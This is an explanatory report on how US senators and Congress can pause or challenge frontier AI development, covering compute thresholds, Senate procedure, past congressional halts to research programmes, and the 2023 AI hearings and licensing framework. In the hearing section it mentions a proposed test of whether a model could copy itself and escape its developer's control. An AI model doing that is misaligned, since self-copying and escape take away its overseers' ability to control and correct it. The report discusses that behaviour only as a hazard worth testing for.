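# How senators and other legislators respond to advances in AI, and their powers to pause or challenge its development

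## What a senate can do to stop or slow research

AI has advanced quickly since 2023, and legislators in the United States and several other countries have responded with hearings, investigations and bills, some of which would pause the most advanced work. The United States Senate matters a great deal, partly because most of the leading developers are American companies and partly because its rules allow a minority of its 100 members to block almost any bill.

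A legislature can *challenge* a developer by questioning or investigating it through letters, hearings and subpoenas, without ordering it to stop. This takes little more than a willing committee chair. A legislature can also impose a *pause*, a temporary stop to developing or releasing a defined class of AI systems. This requires a law, and bills often call it a "moratorium". As of June 2025, Congress had enacted no law that created broad powers over AI development or prohibited it, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff.

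### Which AI systems a law would cover

Legislators often act after a *capability milestone*, a publicly known point at which AI systems do something important that they could not do before, such as the release of a new model or an unexpected action by one. Any law they write must then define which systems it covers. Many bills cover *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but the term is hard to define in law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Under either definition, the threshold rises as competitors improve, so a company about to train a model cannot be sure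 whether the finished model will count as frontier.

So legislators tend to write a numerical threshold into the bill. The most common legal definition of a frontier model is based on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models* by the think tank Third Way. Laws express this total as a power of ten. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would keep about 1,000 such chips busy for a year, and a run of 10²⁶ would keep about 10,000 busy.

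The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on their developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the European threshold as in force and the American one as revoked.

The best argument for a compute threshold is that legislators can apply it before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, points out that a developer can estimate training compute in advance, but can test the model's abilities only after building it and learn its effect on the public only after release. This is a nearly decisive reason to use compute in a bill that would pause training, because nobody can forbid a training run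 based on a test that requires the finished model. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can verify the figure. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold should exempt small firms.

It is less clear how long the threshold would leave them alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by arguing that only a few companies can manage training runs that large, and only once or twice a year. Yet Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10²⁵. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

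Compute is also only a rough measure of danger. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. Early rules counted the computing power used in the initial stage of training, but Brundage and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, and the computing power a finished model uses while it works now matter more than they did. For such reasons, both Heim and Koessler and the California working group would use a threshold only to pick out models for closer examination. Under a pause bill, by contrast, what is illegal depends on the threshold alone. Heim and Koessler would accept precautions based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

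### A pause bill's path through Congress

Suppose a senator introduces a bill that forbids anyone in the United States to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations for the next two years.

The bill goes first to a committee, most likely the one on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Committees take up only a small percentage of the bills that senators introduce, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (updated in October 2026) explains. Under Senate rules, a majority of a committee's members can call a meeting over the chair's objection, but the chair's own party holds most of the seats. The sponsor can also bypass the committee by using Rule XIV to put the bill directly on the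 calendar, the list of measures ready for debate. However, senators leave it to the majority leader to propose which measures on the calendar to take up.

If the leader is willing, he moves that the Senate proceed to the bill. Senators may debate that motion for as long as they like, and opponents can filibuster it by prolonging debate to prevent a vote. The only formal way to break a filibuster is *cloture*, a vote to end debate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (2017), sixteen senators present the cloture motion, the Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and it succeeds only with three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. An absence therefore helps the opponents. Even after cloture, up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow. Once the Senate has agreed to take up the bill, opponents can filibuster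 the bill itself, which supporters again need 60 votes to end.

A bill to pause AI research would normally need 60 votes in the U.S. Senate to end debate, a step called cloture, and then a simple majority to pass. This means 41 senators can block the pause even if the other 59, the House of Representatives and the president all want it. Until 1975, according to the U.S. Senate's history, cloture took two-thirds of the senators voting.

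In the House, a simple majority can end debate and pass the bill, but getting a vote is difficult. The Congressional Research Service notes in an overview of the process that the majority party's leaders have more tools for setting the agenda than their counterparts in the Senate. If House leaders refuse to schedule a vote on the pause, its supporters need 218 of the 435 members to sign a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee. The House must also pass exactly the same text as the Senate.

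Under Article I of the Constitution, the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it by sending it back with his objections. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents its return. If the bill hasn't completed these steps when the two-year Congress ends, it expires, and its sponsors have to start again in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027.

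### Shortcuts, and the senator who objects

The Senate passes many bills by *unanimous consent*. A senator asks the Senate to approve a measure, the presiding officer asks for objections, and if nobody objects, the measure passes within minutes. In this way the Senate can also take up a measure that nobody has yet introduced, according to the Congressional Research Service. Party staff usually check for objections beforehand by emailing every senator an alert, called the "hotline". A senator who replies that he or she would object has placed a "hold" on the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate* (2017) describes the hold as an informal practice, and it has force only because consent must be unanimous.

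A hold sends a bill back to the slow route, with its two rounds of cloture. The bill can still pass, but the majority leader must decide whether it is worth days of floor time that other business could use. For a minor bill, the leader usually decides it is not. A bill to pause AI training would be a major one, and because it would affect large companies and national security, at least one senator would very likely object. Its sponsors would therefore have to plan on needing 60 votes from the start.

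Senators who want a pause might do better to attach it to a *must-pass bill*, one that Congress can hardly leave undone, such as the annual defence bill. Opponents would then have to vote against the whole bill to defeat the pause, and a president would have to veto it. The Senate has no general rule that amendments must concern the subject of the bill, although it does restrict them on spending bills, on budget measures and after cloture. But this opening can be narrow, as an agreement reprinted by the Congressional Research Service shows. In July 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, proposed finishing that year's defence bill with votes on three named amendments, each needing 60 votes, then a vote on a package of 47 others, and no further amendments. The agreement needed unanimous consent, so a single senator who disliked one item could threaten to object to the whole agreement, which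 gives managers a strong reason to keep controversial items out. Leaders can also shut out other senators' amendments by filling every available slot with their own.

A few kinds of measure cannot be filibustered because specific statutes limit debate on them. The best known are budget reconciliation bills, but these must concern spending and revenue, and any senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A ban on training AI models would be easy to challenge on that ground.

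### The levers and their reach

Congress can ban research outright. It can also require a licence or *pre-release testing*, in which the government examines a model before the developer may offer it to others. It can let officials issue an *emergency order*, which tells one developer to slow, restrict or shut down a particular system because of an imminent danger. It can also act indirectly, through chips, lawsuits or the choice of officials. In the table, "ordinary law" means the full process described above: 60 senators for cloture, a majority in each chamber, and the president's signature or a two-thirds override.

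| Lever | Publicly funded work | Private firms | Foreign programmes | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing funds | Stops it | Lose grants and contracts only | Only those with US money | Ordinary law to end one programme early; no vote if Congress simply lets its funding lapse |
| Statutory ban or pause | Yes, if the law covers agencies | Yes, in the United States | No direct reach | Ordinary law |
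| Licensing or pre-release testing | Yes, if the law covers agencies | Yes | Foreign firms that offer models in the United States | Ordinary law |
| Emergency orders | Depends on the law | One developer at a time | Only through their US operations | Ordinary law to create the power; no vote to use it |
| Limits on inputs (chips, data centres) | Yes | Yes | Yes, where they depend on US exports | Ordinary law |
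| Liability for harm | Rarely, because government has broad immunity | Yes, through the courts | Only defendants within reach of US courts | Ordinary law |
| Subpoenas and hearings | Officials give evidence | Executives give evidence; nothing has to stop | Very little | None for a hearing; the chair or a committee majority for a subpoena; the full Senate to enforce it |
| Confirmation of officials | Choice of agency heads | Indirect, through regulators | Indirect, through diplomats | Simple majority |
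| Consent to treaties | Yes | Usually only after a further law | Countries that join | Two-thirds of senators present |

The powers that are easiest for the Senate to use do not stop research by themselves. A hearing needs no floor vote. Confirming a nominee needs only a simple majority, because under precedents set in 2013 and 2017 the same majority can also end debate on the nomination. A dissatisfied minority can still slow confirmations by withholding consent. The Congressional Research Service has calculated that each nomination can then take up to two hours of debate, plus time for the votes. A long list of nominees can therefore crowd out other business.

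Treaties have the widest reach of the measures in the table, because only a treaty would oblige a foreign government to stop its own programme. Export limits on chips can only make that programme slower and more expensive. Treaties are also the hardest to pass. Article II of the Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents can defeat a treaty when all 100 senators are there. The Senate cannot start the process, because the president negotiates with other governments. The House does not vote on the treaty itself, but it does vote on any law needed to carry it out.

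The executive branch may already have some emergency powers to restrict AI. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. The administration used existing law and needed no Senate vote, whereas a new bill authorising the controls would have needed the support of 60 senators. A bipartisan group in Congress objected. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that any such restriction should come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule it. By the end of July, the Congressional Research Service had published a report on the government's disputes with Anthropic, which, according to MeriTalk, raise questions about the government's authority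 to restrict AI providers.

### Public money and private money

Refusing funds is the oldest of these powers, and it is close to absolute against a government programme. The Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out money that Congress has not appropriated by law. An agency whose research money runs out has to stop the research, even if its director or the president wants it to continue. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend any money on a particular project without cutting its budget. Most programmes need new money every year, so their supporters have to win every funding vote to keep them running.

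Congress cannot withhold money from a company that pays for research out of its revenue and its investors' money. It can cancel federal contracts, but the company would lose a customer and keep its staff, chips and models. It can end grants to universities, but that would hurt academic researchers and leave frontier developers largely unaffected. To restrict privately funded research, Congress has to regulate the conduct (through a ban, a licence or liability) or the physical inputs, and each of these requires an ordinary law. The filibuster therefore lets 41 senators protect private research from any new restriction, even though they can use it against a public programme by holding up the money it needs to continue.

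Cutting public spending on AI could make private development harder to oversee. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates advanced models, already has substantially fewer resources than its British counterpart, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. If Congress refused to fund the office, the government would lose its testers while companies continued to train models.

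## Research programmes that Congress stopped before, and one that it left alone

Congress has used its control of public money to stop work on advanced technology before. It ended the American supersonic airliner programme in 1971, suspended nuclear weapons tests in 1992 and closed a Pentagon data-mining programme in 2003. In 1977 and 1978 it considered bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in both private and public laboratories, but passed none. The DNA case is the closest of the four to AI research today, because the scientists had already paused voluntarily and the government's rules bound only researchers who took federal money.

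### The supersonic airliner, 1971

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing the supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were already working on one, the Concorde, and American officials feared losing the market. Kennedy told Congress that the programme faced three main dangers: the engineering might prove too hard, the aircraft might lose money, and the public might not tolerate its sonic booms, the loud shock waves that reach the ground all along the aircraft's route. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel conclude in their history of the project, *The Supersonic Transport*, that all three problems arose and the government carried on anyway.

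In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate them. Boeing's design then grew to more than twice the planned weight, which made the expected booms stronger than those in the test. President Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969. Officials on one panel reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the booms intolerable, and outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin advised him to end the programme. Nixon continued it, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport, and his administration tried to keep both reviews confidential.

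Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, led the Senate opposition to the SST. He moved to strike its funding from the transport appropriations bill, which required only a majority of the senators voting, and did not try to ban supersonic flight. His main opponents, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, represented Washington state, the home of Boeing, and chaired committees and subcommittees that controlled billions of dollars in other spending. The roll calls in the table come from Voteview, a database of congressional votes, except for the House vote of May 1970.

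| Date | Chamber | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1969 | Senate | Strike the SST's money | Failed, 22–58 | Voteview |
| May 1970 | House | Approve the SST's money | Passed, 176–172 | Primack and von Hippel |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Strike $289.9 million | Passed, 52–41 | Voteview |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Strike further money | Passed, 215–204 | Voteview |
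| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Restore the money | Failed, 46–51 | Voteview |
| 12 May 1971 | House | Revive the programme | Passed, 201–195 | Voteview |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Strike $85.3 million for the revival | Passed, 58–37 | Voteview |

After the vote of December 1970, the two chambers agreed to fund the SST until the following March and then vote on it separately. In March, 51 senators voted against further funding, which was enough to end the programme. Under the stricter cloture rule of the time, 51 votes would not have been enough to overcome a filibuster against a ban on supersonic aircraft.

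Proxmire gained about 30 votes in a year because the SST had become a national issue. William Shurcliff, a physicist, ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom from his home in his spare time, and many newspapers reprinted his maps of the "bang zone". Insiders also testified against the programme. Garwin told Congress that one SST would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned that a fleet of 500 supersonic aircraft might damage the ozone layer. The Transportation Department sent each member of Congress a map of the contracts his state could expect, and the SST's opponents answered with one showing that nearly every state would pay more in taxes than it got back. One of Magnuson's aides said afterwards that trading votes and pressuring colleagues had stopped working once the whole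 country was watching. Nixon lost 17 Republican senators in the March vote, Time reported in *How the SST Died*.

Ending the programme led to 7,500 layoffs, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington state. No American manufacturer took over the project, because none thought it could bear the cost of development alone. But research on supersonic flight continued. *Supersonic Cruise Technology* (McLean, 1985) describes a NASA programme that ran from 1971 to 1981, to which several manufacturers contributed their own staff and money. NASA began another in 1990 and had spent an estimated $1.6 billion on it by the time Boeing decided not to build the aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Boeing Abandon Supersonic Jetliner Project* (1999).

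Historians disagree about why the SST lost. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits the sonic boom and the citizens who campaigned against it. Primack and von Hippel also admire the campaigners, but they think Congress withdrew its support mainly because the budget was tight and other needs seemed more urgent. They add that later research made Train's warning about water vapour look less important and the danger from nitrogen oxides more important, so Congress acted while the science was still changing. American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST* argues that the SST's supporters might have won if Boeing had been further along, with more money spent and more jobs at stake.

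They also disagree about whether Congress was right. American Heritage argues that the vote saved the country from a commercial disaster, and notes that two American airlines dropped their options on the Concorde in 1973. Air & Space Magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST* blames politics and entrenched business interests, and doubts that economics was the obstacle. Later events support American Heritage's view, since Boeing again decided against a supersonic airliner in the 1990s, after NASA had paid for much of the research.

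### The nuclear test moratorium, 1992

The senators who wanted to halt nuclear tests in 1992 were worried about missing an opportunity, since the Cold War was over and Russia and France had stopped testing. They argued that the United States could hardly persuade other countries to give up nuclear weapons while it went on testing its own. According to the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), the House voted 237–167 on 4 June for a one-year moratorium that would end if any former Soviet republic carried out a test. Fifty-three senators sponsored a bill to halt testing immediately.

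James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on nuclear forces, thought a simple one-year halt would be a mistake. Experts at the Nevada test site would take it as a sign that the site was about to close, he argued, and would leave before they had finished making existing warheads safer. So he negotiated a compromise with Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, and George Mitchell, the majority leader. The Congressional Record for 3 August 1992 contains the text of their amendment:

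- It forbade all tests before 1 July 1993.
- After that it allowed up to five tests a year and 15 in all, mostly to check new safety features. The president first had to send Congress a report on the planned tests, and Congress had 90 days to disapprove it.
- It forbade underground tests after 30 September 1996. Exon told the Senate that this ban would lift if Russia tested after that date.

Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, thought the amendment went too far. He said most of the tests planned for the coming year were for safety, and he put descriptions of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons into the record. He also objected that the Senate was writing permanent law into a one-year spending bill before the Armed Services Committee had studied it. Exon answered that, according to the laboratories' own experts, 10 to 15 safety tests would be more than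 enough. To the second objection, he replied that his committee had debated the matter at length without agreeing, and that no Congress can bind the next one. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called the measure "irresponsible" in a letter to the Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*.

The Senate adopted the amendment by 68 votes to 26, according to LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban*. Its sponsors had attached it to a must-pass bill that provided $22 billion for energy and water projects. A veto would have held up all that money, including funds for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in President Bush's home state of Texas. Bush accepted the moratorium. He could more easily have blocked a separate bill, because the House majority in June was well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

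President Clinton extended the moratorium, and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate has not approved it, according to The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*. Weapons research continued without full-scale explosions, and supporters had to keep defending the moratorium. In 1995 the Senate's defence bill authorised hydronuclear experiments, which release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and Exon moved to remove that authorisation.

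The moratorium certainly restrained the United States, but its effect on other countries and on the spread of nuclear weapons is still in dispute. Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, said it had made a significant contribution to slowing that spread, in a statement that Exon read to the Senate (Congressional Record). But she was defending her own administration's policy. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Cheney denied a halt would discourage countries such as Iraq and North Korea, and North Korea did test a bomb in 2006.

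### Total Information Awareness, 2003

After the attacks of September 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began developing software to search huge datasets for signs of terrorism. It called the programme Total Information Awareness (TIA), and later changed "Total" to "Terrorism". The DARPA office running the programme also funded AI research on recognising people at a distance by their faces or the way they walked.

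Many legislators feared that the government would end up searching the private records of ordinary Americans. The choice of Admiral John Poindexter as director added to their concern. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, although an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Conservative groups such as the Eagle Forum and Americans for Tax Reform opposed the programme, as did the American Civil Liberties Union.

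Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, led the effort in Congress, which began with a partial restriction. A February 2003 spending law required the Pentagon to report on privacy before continuing the research and to get Congress's approval before using the results, according to Route Fifty's *Congress will watch TIA watch for terrorists* (2003). In July the House wrote a similar limit on deployment into the next defence spending bill, while the Senate voted to cut off the research money as well. Wyden told Government Executive, for *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003), that he had another reason to press on after discovering that the programme was also paying for a website where people could bet on terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned in August to try to save TIA.

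In September, House and Senate negotiators chose the Senate's version and ordered the Pentagon to close the office immediately. The House approved the bill by 407 votes to 15, according to Global Issues' *Congress Defunds Controversial 'Total Information' Program*, and the Senate passed it the next day. That margin is a poor measure of opposition to TIA, because the bill contained $368 billion for the armed forces and few members would have rejected it to save one research office.

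Congress let some of the work continue, although Wyden said, "The lights are out." The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658* (2003), in the Congressional Record, forbade any spending on TIA but exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, which a classified annex described. The government could use those tools in military operations abroad, and in intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. Secrecy News (2003) pointed out that the intelligence agencies already had a similar research programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. A few of the office's other projects could move elsewhere within DARPA, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the EFF (2003), a digital rights group.

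Wyden's side therefore won a limited victory. The law also covered "any successor program", so the Pentagon could not rename TIA and continue. But because the annex was secret, the public could not tell how much of the research the exemption protected. Global Issues overstated what Congress did when it reported that the bill barred the technology from every other programme. Congress did not pass Senator Russ Feingold's broader proposal, the Data Mining Moratorium Act, which would have limited similar programmes across the government.

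### The recombinant DNA bills, 1977 to 1978

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally make a dangerous germ. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. The scientists voted to continue the ban on the most worrying experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set safety levels for the rest. Researchers would also have to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

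Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the scientists were making public policy and that "they were making it in private". His first bill, which he introduced with two Republicans in 1975, would only have created a commission to study scientific breakthroughs, and the Senate did not pass it (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*).

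The guidelines that the NIH issued in 1976 bound only researchers who took federal grants, so a drug company that used its own money could ignore them. The bills of 1977 were meant to close this gap. Congress couldn't do it by simply declaring that the guidelines applied to everyone, because the NIH enforced them through its review of grant applications, and a company that had never applied had no grant to lose. Any law for private laboratories would need its own inspectors and penalties.

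Meanwhile, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted on its own. Harvard and MIT stopped their higher-risk experiments at the city council's request while a board of eight citizens studied the question. Time reported that the council let the work resume in February 1977 under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. According to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, scientists were relieved but saw that other cities might be harsher, and many asked Congress for a single set of national rules. By spring, people on all sides expected a law and were arguing mainly about its contents.

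Kennedy's bill went much further than most researchers wanted. It would have created a national commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists. The commission would have licensed and inspected laboratories and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill. Some legislators now propose similar licensing systems for AI.

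The scientists mainly argued against the bill on the grounds that the danger had turned out to be smaller than they had feared. In October 1977, one of those who had called for the pause in 1974 wrote that experts on infectious disease almost unanimously agreed that the weakened bacteria could not cause disease, even with a piece of foreign DNA inside them. Opponents of the bill argued that only a clear and substantial threat could justify a new bureaucracy with power over the content and methods of research, and that no such threat existed. They could also point to benefits of the research, since earlier in 1977 researchers had put the rat gene for insulin into bacteria and copied it in large quantities.

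These arguments were persuasive partly because of who made them. Sullivan noticed at the time, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, that some of the people trying to weaken Kennedy's bill had first raised the alarm. The bill would have regulated their own laboratories, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they had an equal interest in 1974, when they asked for the pause, which makes it harder to dismiss their change of mind as self-serving.

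Supporters of a law also split over preemption. Universities wanted federal rules that would displace stricter local ones. Kennedy's bill had no strong provision of this kind. The House bill did, but Harvard withdrew its support when an amendment weakened the provision, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Paul Rogers, the Florida Democrat who led the work in the House, countered with a version that restored the strong provision, and it was out of committee by June 1978. But the House and Senate still disagreed, and the fear that had driven the bills was fading. None became law before that Congress ended.

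The federal government never forced private laboratories to stop. The pause was voluntary, apart from the pressure that Cambridge put on its two universities, and most of the postponed research went ahead once scientists were satisfied that it was safe. Spivak and his co-authors argue that Congress was slow because national action needed a consensus among scientists, not because it lacked interest. Kennedy would have answered that this let scientists veto their own regulation. Both accounts fit what happened, since Congress began to write a national law when biologists wanted one, and the bills stalled when biologists turned against it. The outcome looks good today mainly because the biologists were right about the weakened bacteria.

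The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. In the 1970s, universities that depended on federal grants did much of the DNA research, so the NIH guidelines already covered a good part of the field, whereas private companies now pay for most frontier AI research. Biologists could also test their main fear fairly quickly, by checking whether the bacteria survived and caused disease. A legislature that waits for AI researchers to agree might wait much longer.

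### What the successful stops had in common

In these four cases, Congress stopped research only when the government was paying for it. The SST, the nuclear tests and TIA all depended on federal money, and their opponents used spending bills that had to pass in some form. Congress did not create a regulator in any of the four cases. The bills to create one for recombinant DNA research had to pass on their own, and they failed.

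The successful sponsors also targeted a particular programme and left related work alone. NASA kept studying supersonic flight, the weapons laboratories could still plan safety tests, and the intelligence agencies kept some of their data tools. This narrow scope made it easier for wavering members to vote yes, but it also let much of the knowledge survive. Feingold's wider moratorium on data mining failed.

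Each of the three programmes that Congress stopped had opponents in both parties. In the two most technical debates, over the SST and the nuclear tests, the winning side could also cite experts who knew the programme well. In the DNA debate, the leading experts had changed sides by the time Congress was ready to act.

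## The Senate after ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more powerful model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter in response. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that they wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause but did not explain how. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

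Few bills pass both chambers of Congress in six months, and the companies did not pause voluntarily either. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, because they were in a "race to the bottom". By September more than 30,000 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). The institute also pointed to what governments had done since March, including hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Only part of this can be credited to the letter, since the EU was already writing its law when the letter came out.

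### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Two months after GPT-4 came out, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on how to regulate AI. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of software imitating his voice, with words written by ChatGPT. The senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records what the three witnesses proposed.

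| Witness | New federal agency | Licences | Other proposals | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | Yes, for models above a threshold of ability | Safety tests before release; independent audits | No |
| Gary Marcus, emeritus professor at New York University | Yes, at cabinet level | Yes, once the developer has shown that the benefits outweigh the harms | Power to recall products; money for safety research; an international agency | Signed the letter, but preferred to delay mass releases |
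| Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM | No at first, though she later accepted that one might be needed | Potentially, for some systems | Rules for risky uses of AI, not for the technology itself | Doubted that it was practical |

Altman's plan came closest to regulating frontier models themselves. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked him where the law should draw the line, Altman said a limit on training compute would be easiest, but he preferred to define dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent.

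Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. The request could also have been self-interested, since a licence that only rich companies can afford protects them from competitors. Marcus warned the senators about this, and Altman agreed that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

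Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked about the pause. He described the letter as calling for a moratorium on any further AI development, and Marcus corrected him, because the signatories had asked only for a halt to systems beyond GPT-4. But Marcus didn't defend the six-month pause. He said he had signed to draw attention to the problem, and he thought it more important to hold back products until their makers could show the products were safe. He was most worried about companies releasing a system to 100 million people with no outside review.

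Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. By his own account, the pause would have had little effect on OpenAI. He objected to a fixed six-month pause because nobody had said what should happen when it ended, and he wanted standards that a model would have to pass instead. He expected that developers would one day find something they did not understand and would need to stop. Hawley suggested to Montgomery that a pause would give people time to write such standards. She answered only that she was unsure how practical a pause would be.

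Two Democrats then rejected the idea. Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries would keep going. Cory Booker of New Jersey said, "There will be no pause", because no body existed to enforce one. That was true, but it was an odd objection from a senator, since Congress could have created such a body. Blumenthal's point was harder to answer. Marcus replied that the United States could continue its research while limiting massive-scale releases, but that would not have satisfied anyone who thought training itself was dangerous. Nobody on the subcommittee argued for the pause, although Hawley's questions were sympathetic to it.

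Licensing had much more support, from both parties. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear plants, which nobody can build without a licence, and wanted an agency that could revoke an AI developer's licence. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and needed an agency that could. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, found it hard to imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. She accepted the principle after Altman explained that he had much more powerful future systems in mind, but said the design would need a lot of thought.

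Hawley was the main sceptic of an agency. He argued that regulators usually end up under the control of the companies they oversee, and proposed giving anyone harmed by AI the right to sue. Marcus thought this would be too slow, since a lawsuit can take a decade. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful by itself. Blumenthal did not oppose an agency, but after a career mostly in law enforcement he expected the companies to "run circles around" any regulator that lacked money and scientists.

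### The licensing framework of September 2023

That September Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for a law that combined the two approaches, with Hawley accepting a regulator while keeping the lawsuits he had wanted. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the framework had five parts: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal liability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

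The senators' proposal would have required companies to get a licence for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023). The oversight body could have audited companies that applied. People could have sued a company whose AI breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or harmed them in other ways, according to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The senators also wanted to make clear that AI companies could not use Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

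The framework would have given the government a more lasting power than a six-month pause, because a licensing body can hold back a dangerous model at any time and for as long as necessary. The extent of that power depended on details the senators had not settled. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), described the main duty as registration, and a regulator that can only register companies has much less power than one that can refuse them. The framework also gave GPT-4 as an example of the models it would cover without defining them, and a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would now cover a large part of the industry.

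Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. The framework was a statement of principles, so the Senate could not vote on it. The two senators later introduced a narrower bill on testing advanced models before release.

### Schumer's forums and the roadmap

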